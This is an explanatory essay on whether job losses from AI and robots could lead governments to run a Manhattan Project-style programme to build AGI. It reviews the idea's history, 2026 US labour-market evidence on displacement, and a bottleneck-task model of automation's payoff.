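# Will job losses from AI and robots lead governments to build AGI in a Manhattan Project?

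## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to take over building the most powerful AI systems, much as the United States government took charge of building the atomic bomb. In one version of this forecast, AI and robots take over more and more paid work until the job losses become impossible to ignore, and some government responds with a crash programme. A crash programme is a publicly funded effort that spends very heavily to reach a technical goal in a few years. The goal here would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work.

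The model for such a programme is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began with a fear among physicists who had fled Europe, including Leo Szilard, that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. People mocked and ignored Szilard's appeals for secrecy until experimental results won most scientists over, according to *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts a government AGI project for reasons of national security. Roosevelt approved an expanded effort in October 1941, the Army took it over in 1942, and the first test explosion came in July 1945. The project cost around $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Unemployment had dominated American politics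 through the 1930s, but it played no part in the decision to build the bomb.

A Manhattan Project for AGI could change how fast the technology arrives, how secretly people develop it and who controls it, all of which affect the risk of catastrophe. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the effects of merging Western development into a single project, which they think would probably require a large role for the US government. A single project would give spies fewer places to attack and might reduce racing among Western developers. Its effect on the race with China is much harder to predict, because a faster American effort could ease the pressure by widening the lead, or it could push China to speed up as well. They found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, though Forethought's summary of the piece says they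 tentatively guess it would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought research note, discusses the extreme case in which AI improves so explosively that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

### Narrow AI, general AI and displacement

Narrow AI is designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading scans or steering a warehouse robot. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an extreme example. AGI is far more general, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Under one common definition, AGI outperforms 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do jobs that require physical work, such as fitting a boiler.

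The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are far too versatile to count as narrow AI, but they do not yet do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Before such models existed, Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that there is no sharp line between AI and AGI, only "different machines whose abilities have different degrees of generality." If he is right, a government may never face a clear moment at which to start building AGI, and job losses that seem to be caused by narrow AI may come from systems already well on the way to being general.

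Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because machines do work that people did. A company that stops recruiting junior staff or halves a translator's hours for this reason has displaced labour, even if the unemployment rate doesn't change.

RethinkX's *Myth*, a page from a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues that machines can displace workers on a large scale without AGI, because all that matters is whether they can perform the tasks, and narrow capabilities accumulate task by task. The forecast of a jobs-driven AGI programme needs something like this to be true. If only AGI could put large numbers of people out of work, the job losses would come too late to prompt a programme to build it. But RethinkX also makes a stronger claim that fits the forecast less well. It expects that by the 2040s there will be virtually nothing a person can do that a machine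 cannot do better and more cheaply, with or without AGI. It reaches this conclusion partly by tying AGI to consciousness and "sapient" intelligence. If AGI just means matching people at essentially all cognitive work, those machines would be AGI. The more modest claim that tools well short of AGI can displace many workers first is still worth keeping.

### The argument in five steps

The route from lost jobs to a government AGI programme has five steps, and each has to hold given the ones before it.

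1. Displacement becomes large and visible. It has to be both. A slow fall in hiring could add up to a great deal of lost work without many people blaming machines for it, and politicians rarely respond to a loss that nobody has noticed.

2. Displacement raises the economic payoff from AGI, the public pressure on governments, or the strategic stakes between states. Cheap machine labour might make still more capable machines look like a better investment. Workers might demand that somebody do something. Or a government might look at a rival's automated factories and worry about falling behind.

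3. These pressures favour building general AI over slowing it down or sharing out its gains. This is far from automatic, because a government with angry voters could also tax the machines, pay people who lose their jobs, or restrict the technology. Tomasik thought that wider attention to AI might cut either way. Public pressure could help to curb an arms race, as opposition to nuclear weapons did, or the attention could speed the race up.

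4. The state builds general AI in one programme, instead of leaving the job to firms. The firms in question are the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they are already trying.

5. The state has the means. It needs legal authority, money, computing power and researchers, and private companies currently hold much of the last two.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that a government could want AGI without running the project itself. It grants that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single powerful oracle and army that could do anything on command. But it suggests AGI might instead resemble "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of production processes, each with its own tools and infrastructure. A government could then keep its military uses of AI secret without controlling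 the whole industry. An economy in which AI has displaced many kinds of worker looks more like the second case. A state monopoly seems less likely to arise there, because machines would be doing thousands of different jobs for thousands of different employers.

The argument needs only one of three motives, money, public pressure or rivalry, but they lead to different outcomes. A bigger economic payoff gives private firms a reason to build AGI, so a state may not need to step in. Angry workers may want the government to slow AI down or compensate them. Rivalry leads most naturally to a state programme, but it can arise without job losses. Anyone defending the forecast therefore has to follow one motive from job losses to a state programme, or show how several combine, rather than switch motives between steps.

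Causation is harder to establish, because better AI would both put people out of work and alarm generals and ministers. If a government launches an AGI programme in a year of mass layoffs, the layoffs may have caused the programme, or the same advances in AI may have caused both. To tell which, we would need to know whether the government would have launched the same programme at about the same time if the same AI had arrived but employment had held up. If it would have, the job losses did not cause the programme.

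### Which kinds of government involvement count

An AGI Manhattan Project is a state-directed programme that concentrates money, computing power and researchers in one urgent effort to build AGI. Governments can get involved in AI in many weaker ways, and the prediction would be easy to confirm if any of those counted as a Manhattan Project.

| Form of involvement | What the government does | Is it an AGI Manhattan Project? |
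|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pays universities and companies to study AI | No |
| Contracts | Buys AI systems and services from firms | No |
| Public stake | Owns part of an AI company, or gives citizens a share, without directing its research | No |
| Consortium | Joins firms or other countries in a shared effort | Only if governments direct it, and it concentrates resources on an urgent push for AGI |
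| Nationalisation | Takes ownership and control of a company or its key assets | Only if it then uses them for an urgent push for AGI |
| Single state project | Directs one concentrated, urgent effort to build AGI | Yes |

Research funding is by far the oldest of these. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the Defense Department provided most federal support for AI research, mainly through its research agency DARPA. That money helped to create the field, but it was not a crash programme for AGI.

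A consortium of governments is harder to classify, because it could work urgently or run more like a utility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the pros and cons of an international project, and in a related discussion Forethought researchers compare projects under the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition. One of their models is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. An Intelsat for AGI that moved at the pace of an ordinary utility would not be a Manhattan Project, however many governments joined.

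Ownership is a poor guide to whether a government is running a Manhattan Project. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, both under government contract. So private firms can take part in a Manhattan Project as long as the state directs the whole. A government could also nationalise a frontier AI laboratory to slow its work, taking extensive control for the opposite purpose.

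People use the name "Manhattan Project" loosely. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that writers commonly apply the analogy to the AGI work of DeepMind, a company, as well as to military AI. The US government has also used it for the Genesis Mission of 2025, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has started, or plans to start, a state project to build AGI.

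### Where the idea came from

Most elements of the claim were already present in 1997. *Artificial general intelligence* (2018), a repost of a Wikipedia article, credits Mark Gubrud with introducing the term AGI that year, in a discussion of fully automated military production. That discussion appeared in his paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mainly about molecular manufacturing, hypothetical machinery that would assemble products from molecules and copy itself. Gubrud expected a race to begin once such machinery seemed achievable with about five years of effort. Governments and militaries would coordinate the national efforts, with heavy involvement from industry. He used the phrase "Manhattan Project" for the sort of effort that some countries could not afford. But he thought that without a threat as compelling as the one behind the atomic bomb, scepticism would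 prevail and research would have to depend on its immediate payoffs.

Gubrud also expected wage labour to disappear, leaving city populations stranded without work, and he thought economic insecurity might bring demagogues to power and make conflict between states more likely. But in the main line of his account, the technology comes first, and governments face the job losses after the race. Early unemployment might produce aggressive leaders who then race harder for the next technology, but establishing that feedback loop would take an extra argument.

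The catchphrases owe a lot to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who led the company Novamente and the AGI project OpenCog. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported his claim that a Manhattan Project-style effort could produce general AI in less than a decade, and remarked that he probably had a vested interest in saying so. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel asked whether really fast progress would take "a full-on 'AGI Manhattan Project'" or something smaller, then described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress. He was explaining what he could do with more money, not forecasting what governments would do.

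Goertzel coined the term "AGI Sputnik moment" in a 2011 interview. According to LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry in the wiki of a forum where people discuss AI, he meant an impressive demonstration that would convince the general public and private organisations that AGI was practical, and he hoped it would bring in funding for OpenCog. He was not predicting state funding, though it is natural to read the term that way because Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, set off the space race and years of government spending on both sides. He and his co-author Pitt also argued that progress after such a moment would be so rapid that regulation would be futile or dangerous, so safety research had to come before the moment.

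Mass layoffs might also convince people that AGI is feasible, though more slowly. Losing a job to a machine is fairly persuasive evidence that machines can do that particular job, but it falls short of showing that AGI is feasible. The experience also may not make anyone eager to fund more AI.

By 2017 the phrase had taken on the meaning Goertzel left out. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* carried an interview in which Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, called for the federal government to respond to China's AI plans at its highest levels, as it had to Sputnik. He was struck by a Chinese estimate that AI could raise economic growth by 26 per cent by 2030. The economic payoff was therefore part of the case for a government response, because a rival might get it first.

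Tomasik came closest to connecting automation, panic and governments, in a long essay he wrote mostly in 2014. He expected a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adapt together as AI gradually improves. He thought partial forms of AGI would upend society many times before anyone finished a fully human-level system. He also expected the Sputnik moments to come early, because companies and militaries are not stupid enough to ignore an AI of almost human intelligence, and he guessed that an all-out arms race might multiply funding by ten or perhaps fifty. He thought governments might take control, as in the Manhattan Project, and keep the advances secret, and that they might take over completely if people began to panic.

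Tomasik did not trace that panic to unemployment. He was fairly relaxed about jobs, expecting that as automation spread, more and more people would work on the automation itself, building and repairing systems and producing data to train them. He brought up stolen jobs only to suggest that people might come to hate AIs the way they have hated immigrants. Such hatred seems more likely to lead to a ban or a riot than to a crash programme.

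Tomasik also sketched two fictional futures, neither of which combines displaced workers with a state AGI project. In the first, the United States, China, Russia, France and other military powers respond to impressive AGI research around 2040 by investing heavily, and the world ends up doing ten times as much AGI research as twenty years before. The only jobs mentioned are the well-paid ones that draw students into AGI research for their countries' defence. Tomasik admitted that this scenario left out the "possibly dominating" effects of economically driven AI. In the second, AI grows out of Silicon Valley's digital assistants, competition pushes people to hand over more and more of their work, and by 2110 the world moves too fast for biological humans to take part. This scenario includes no national crash programme. He expected most of the first scenario to be wrong, and the dates in both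 now look far too late.

Later calls for a crash effort added other reasons. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence* proposed public money for AI projects determined to be safe and beneficial, then discussed "a new Manhattan Project". Martin and Halina list Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Ron Brachman, a former DARPA official, among those who called for a Manhattan Project or thought one would probably be needed. The British political strategist Dominic Cummings asked in *On the referendum #31* how large a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have to be. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) linked the moment of danger to a "runway", the stage when researchers understand the problem well enough for massive spending to solve it quickly.

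The labour version of the claim, that job losses would themselves push a state to build AGI, seems to have no founding text. It combines job losses from forecasts like RethinkX's, upheaval from Gubrud and Tomasik, and a government that reacts from the Sputnik comparison. The earlier writers did not provide the causal link between these parts.

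## How much work AI and robots have displaced so far

The first step in the argument is that AI and robots cause large, visible job losses. The best evidence comes from the United States, which publishes detailed employment figures every month. Hiring there has slowed in some of the occupations where AI is most useful, especially for people in their early twenties. But layoffs are close to record lows, and unemployment in November 2026 was lower than a year earlier.

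### Whether narrow AI is taking the jobs

Much of the automation that offices have adopted since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 runs on general-purpose language models. The simplest version of the forecast, in which narrow AI puts people out of work and the government later builds AGI in response, therefore no longer fits office work very well. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reported that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

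Most robots at work today are still specialised, so "narrow AI" remains a fair description for physical work. A welding arm in a car factory can't stack shelves, for example, and a driverless taxi can only drive.

For offices, the forecast should be that partly general AI displaces people first and fully general AI comes later. This leaves a government less time to act, because frontier laboratories supply many of the models that offices use, and an improvement that lets a model do more of a paralegal's job also brings it closer to AGI. By the time office job losses became impossible to ignore, the laboratories might be close to building AGI, and a state would have less reason to start its own programme.

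On the other hand, if one model were replacing paralegals, programmers and call-centre staff at the same time, ministers would find it much harder to deny that AGI was feasible than if specialised robots had replaced warehouse workers.

### Low unemployment and slow hiring

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had largely expected a gain of more than 90,000. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that the unemployment rate had nevertheless fallen over the year from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent, and the number of unemployed people from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

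The low unemployment rate is only partly reassuring. Gould pointed out in *A weakening labor market*, a commentary for the Economic Policy Institute, that unemployment fell slightly in November because people left the labour force. After downward revisions to September and October, job growth over three months averaged only 47,000 a month. But weak job growth isn't good evidence of automation. The workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed, so the country needs fewer new jobs each month to keep unemployment from rising.

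A simple model shows how slow hiring and low unemployment can go together. Suppose that each month a fraction *s* of people in work become unemployed, and a fraction *f* of unemployed people find work. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, which gives a rate of

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

As an illustration, if *s* is 1 per cent and *f* is 24 per cent, unemployment settles at 4 per cent. If jobes become harder to find and *f* falls to 20 per cent, unemployment rises to almost 4.8 per cent. But if employers also let fewer people go, so that *s* falls to 0.83 per cent, the rate returns to 4 per cent, even though anyone who loses a job now searches for about five months on average instead of four.

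American employers made 5.4 million hires in September, equal to 3.4 per cent of employment, and laid off 1.6 million people, or about 1 per cent of payrolls, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

Displacement can also happen without anyone becoming unemployed. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to process claims, and 10 of them leave each year. If AI lets the other 90 handle all the work, the insurer can eliminate 10 jobs without layoffs by not replacing the people who left. Those who would have filled those jobs may take other work, stay in education or give up looking. None of them count as unemployed, because the official rate generally covers only people without work who have looked for it in the past four weeks.

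### Whether AI is behind the slow hiring

Many alarming numbers about AI and work measure exposure, which is how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Exposure shows where to look for displacement, but a highly exposed occupation may not have lost any jobs. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do. It found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find signs of slower hiring of young people.

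Firms also report little effect on jobs so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, collected several of these reports. In Census Bureau data, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Four-fifths of executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said that AI had yet to change their headcount or improve productivity. A large Danish study found that AI had rearranged workers' tasks without affecting their employment, hours or pay.

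The strongest evidence of displacement concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first documented it in August 2025.

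The 19 per cent is measured relative to the employment of less-exposed young people, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these jobs have disappeared. If employment of the less-exposed group had grown by 10 per cent, for example, employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen by about 11 per cent.

The timing also raises doubts about how much of the gap is due to AI. Hiring of young people into exposed jobs fell markedly around 2022, when AI could do very little of the work in those jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Two of the papers SIEPR reviewed found that the decline in hiring started between those two events. Nemecek, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, described a similar result from an analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, in which the graduates of 2021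 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates, and more slowly, than earlier classes.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors responded by adding controls for other possible causes. With these controls, the drop among entry-level workers doesn't become notable until 2024. By then the models were much better and many more firms were using them, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

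In a Cleveland Fed commentary, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs (*f* in the model above has fallen), but they aren't leaving their jobs any faster than before (*s* has not risen).

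The Dallas Fed reached a somewhat different conclusion in January 2026. It attributed the lower employment of young people in exposed occupations mainly to fewer of them moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as many school and college leavers do. It gave little weight to slow job finding among the unemployed. The Dallas Fed was explaining the fall in employment and the other bank the rise in unemployment, so they could both be right. Neither found that layoffs were the main cause.

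Researchers disagree even about whether exposure is linked to unemployment. SIEPR divided workers into five groups by exposure and found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. That is hard to reconcile with Kaymak's result. The answer may depend on how researchers score exposure, and some scores, including the one SIEPR used, are older than ChatGPT.

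*Aggregate or Structural?*, a brief for the Richmond Fed by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), tries to estimate how much of the slowdown AI could explain at most. It tracks the monthly chance that an unemployed person leaves unemployment, from July 2023 to March 2026, grouping workers by exposure to AI and by how firmly attached they were to the labour force. The chance fell most for firmly attached workers in exposed occupations, but they make up a small share of the unemployed, so they accounted for at most about a third of the overall decline. Workers in less-exposed occupations accounted for roughly half.

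Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the extra decline among exposed workers to AI. But some of it could have happened because many exposed occupations hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Either way, most of the slowdown in job finding occurred outside the group where AI's effect should be clearest.

The summer of 2026 should have been a good time to see whether AI was shutting graduates out of work altogether. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates all start looking for work at once, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They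 also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

The study found no spike in unemployment among graduates and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026. The study found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations that people can do remotely, which might be due as much to employers' doubts about training juniors remotely as to AI.

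A result like this can't rule out a modest effect, because a household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates. It also doesn't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop may well feel that AI took her career. Employment in the exposed occupation is lower without her, but she doesn't add to unemployment because she has a job.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The actual total is 31.9 million, about 4.5 per cent below the roughly 33.4 million expected on that path. The researchers said the missing workers are "not being hired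 in the first place."

The estimated gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs depends heavily on the trend line used. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which is less than half of the gap. The rest is jobs that would have been added if employment had followed the trend. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. A general shortage of workers seems a less likely explanation, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Since AI is only one of several possible causes of the weakness in white-collar work, the 1.5 million is best treated as an upper limit on the number of white-collar jobs that AI has eliminated or prevented from being created so far.

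Most of these data stop in the spring or summer of 2026, and the models have kept improving since. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, there could hardly be useful displacement data from before then, and the small effects up to mid-2026 are weak evidence about 2027.

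### Announced layoffs and the delayed wave

Layoffs matter to the forecast beyond their number because they have a date, a company name and often a stated reason. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November total at 75,321, up 71 per cent from October. The total for the first eleven months was 692,510, down 41 per cent from the same months of 2025. Technology companies announced the most cuts of any industry, and their total rose by 16 per cent.

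Although total job cuts are falling, employers are blaming AI for many more of them. They attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times as many as in October. The total from January to November was 142,393, about a fifth of all cuts and 160 per cent more than a year earlier. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports these figures from Challenger and adds that most of November's AI cuts came from outside the technology industry. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

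These numbers are tiny compared with the whole labour market. They average about 13,000 announced cuts a month, while employers in the country lay off about 1.6 million people a month. The comparison is rough, because an announced cut may take years to happen or never happen.

Employers that blame job cuts on AI may be giving the wrong reason. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research noted that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up money for AI investment, or to undo over-hiring during the pandemic. Cutting jobs to pay for data centres isn't displacement, even though AI is the cause, because no machine has taken over the work. Voters may not care much about this distinction. If employers keep naming AI in their announcements, the public could come to believe that AI is displacing workers on a large scale before that shows up in the statistics.

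Lichtenberg reported that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last through 2027, and AI displacement to have a larger effect in later years. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated that the whole transition to AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or roughly 15 million people. They would not all be displaced at once, and many would find other work.

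Their argument rests on what happened to routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. The share of Americans in these jobs dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards, rather than declining smoothly as computers and machines improved. On this view, firms put off painful reorganisations while business is good, then carry them out when they need to save money. Goldman economists had already suggested in October 2025 that the full effects of AI might not be apparent until a recession, so the quiet of 2026 is at most weak evidence against their argument, though it doesn't support it.

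Sceptics think that large job losses may never come. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, as AI does more of the core task and people spend more time checking and supervising. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having somebody to share the blame. His point explains slow change in good times quite well, but it is less convincing for a recession, when managers who like having subordinates may no longer have the budget for them.

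### Robots and driverless cars

Robots have a longer record than language models, and the best-known estimate of their effect covers 1990 to 2007. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets by the share of their workers in industries adopting robots. They estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The effect was concentrated in particular places and small for the nation as a whole.

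According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 per cent, which brought the number in operation to 5 million. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 per cent, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation expects installations worldwide to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be fast but not explosive growth.

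The 38,500 robots installed in the United States in a year come to 0.23 per thousand workers, with about 166 million people in work. If all of them were additions rather than replacements for old machines, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate implies that they would lower the share of people in work by about 0.05 percentage points. This is only an order of magnitude, because today's robots may displace more or fewer people than those of the 1990s. Even an effect several times larger would be hard to detect in the monthly jobs figures.

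Robots are also moving beyond the factory. Sales of professional service robots, which work in places like warehouses, hospitals and shops, rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 117,000 of these. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, when it still employed about 1.5 million people.

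Humanoid robots get far more attention than their work so far justifies. Agility Robotics' Digit began paid work in 2024, carrying plastic containers in a warehouse in the US state of Georgia, and a few car makers have tried humanoids on their production lines. According to The Robot Report, the robotics federation thinks humanoids still need to reach human-level dexterity and productivity if they are to fill gaps in the workforce.

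Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that people constantly underestimate how long deployment takes. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates the time it takes to develop an idea, to generate hype, to deploy a product at scale and to reshape an economy. He says that software typically needs twenty years or more to scale up because businesses have to reorganise around it, and that hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy has taken more than fifty years of deployment at scale, even for technologies as important as home electricity and the shipping container.

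Driverless cars are his best example. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, led the US market, but its fleet was still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars. Its cars also depend on remote staff, who can give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and on gig workers, who shut doors that passengers have left open.

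In mid-2026, Brooks expected Waymo to grow from five major US cities to ten by the end of the year. Waymo had passed that by September, when Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach fifty major US cities before 2028. That prediction still looks safe, since Waymo was preparing to enter only about a dozen more.

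Waymo's fleet may soon grow faster than its service area. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report that the company wants to go from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. But Waymo could have displaced only a small number of drivers so far. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. If a full-time driver manages twenty trips a day, those rides would take about 2,500 drivers.

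Brooks's case is weaker for office software. In one household survey cited by SIEPR, more than 40 per cent of employed Americans were using AI at work less than four years after ChatGPT's release. AI has spread much faster than Linux, the operating system Brooks uses to show how slowly software catches on. He could fairly reply that using a tool is easier than rebuilding a business around it, and the Census Bureau still finds that only about 20 per cent of firms use AI. But his twenty-year figure comes from a period when people had to do all the rebuilding. If AI agents can do part of that work, past technologies may be a poor guide.

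### How much displacement the forecast needs

Nobody has established how much job loss would lead governments to launch crash programmes, so any threshold is a judgement. The labour economist Guy Berger offers a reasonable yardstick in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). He defines persistent mass unemployment as something on the scale of 2009 to 2013 or worse, for longer. US unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in that period and stayed above 7 per cent until late 2013. Berger is reasonably confident that AI won't cause anything like that, and thinks its average effect on the labour market so far has been very small.

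Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. With today's labour force, the lower figure would mean about 17 million unemployed people, 10 million more than in November 2026. Even on the very generous assumption that AI caused all of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs and that each one should add a person to the unemployed count, the unemployment rate would still be below 5 per cent.

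A smaller loss might be enough if it came quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, weekly claims for unemployment benefit jumped above 3 million, and Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in the same week. In November 2026, claims were about 195,000 a week. Slow hiring doesn't cause a sudden jump in claims. It mostly hurts young people who never got the job and can't easily tell whether AI, interest rates or bad luck was responsible.

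Displacement is most likely to become both large and visible in the way Goldman describes, with firms cutting exposed jobs because of a recession and then not refilling them. Goldman isn't forecasting a recession for 2027. Without one, AI would have to cause layoffs in a growing economy, which it has barely begun to do.

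## Whether partial automation raises the payoff from general AI

AI and robots have displaced few people so far, but economists have good reason to think that AGI would become more valuable if they displaced many more. Once machines do most of the work in a process, the tasks people still do limit how fast the whole process can go. An engineering firm that can design a bridge in an afternoon gains little if the safety checks still take a year. It would pay far more for a machine that could do the checks than it would have paid when the design also took a year. Job losses could lead to AGI in this way without angry voters or a foreign rival. The argument is weak at its last step, from a higher payoff to a government project, because companies could also profit from building AGI.

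### How bottleneck tasks limit output

A bottleneck task is one that people still do and that limits total output however cheap the automated tasks become. Economists model this by treating output as a combination of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. The elasticity of substitution, *s* (a different *s* from the one in the unemployment formula), measures how well they substitute. If the price of one task rises by 1 per cent relative to another, buyers use *s* per cent less of it relative to the other. When *s* is below 1, doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital that is short of surgeons can't solve the problem by reading more scans.

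Taking *s* = 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, because total output is then the harmonic mean of the outputs of all the tasks. To find it, divide 1 by the output of each task, take the average, and divide 1 by that average. Suppose a workforce *L* starts out spread evenly over the tasks, which gives an output of *L*. Then machines take over a share *b* of the tasks at almost no cost and do as much of them as anyone wants. For those tasks, 1 divided by output is practically zero. The workers all move to the other tasks, which now get *L*/(1 − *b*) of labour each. The average is therefore (1 − *b*) × (1 − *b*)/*L*, and total output approaches *L*/(1 − *b*)². For any *s* below 1, the formula is

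*Y* = *L*(1 − *b*)^(1/(*s* − 1)).

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if displaced workers move to other tasks | Extra output from the next tenth, if they move | Output if displaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *L* | 0.23*L* | *L* |
| 0.5 | 4*L* | 2.25*L* | 2*L* |
| 0.8 | 25*L* | 75*L* | 5*L* |
| 0.9 | 100*L* | No limit set by labour | 10*L* |

Automating each further tenth of tasks is worth more than automating the tenth before it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this to answer the objection that AI will spread too slowly to change growth much. It argues that even if automation takes many decades, the final tasks are worth substantially more than the early ones.

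The example fits the forecast poorly in one respect. Its machines cost almost nothing, so practically all income goes to workers. At 90 per cent automation every worker earns 100 times as much as before, and it is hard to imagine anyone demanding an emergency programme. Hardship appears only if people who lose their jobs can't move to the remaining tasks. The tenth of the workforce still employed then earns 100 times its old wage, and everyone else earns nothing.

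Real machines also need chips, electricity and buildings. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh let the supply of capital limit what machines can do. In their model, automation at first benefits workers almost exclusively. As it spreads, total wages stop rising and then fall, while the returns to capital grow faster than output. The gain from full automation depends heavily on how much capital there is. It only doubles output in one of their examples, but raises output elevenfold in another, where there is ten times as much capital as labour.

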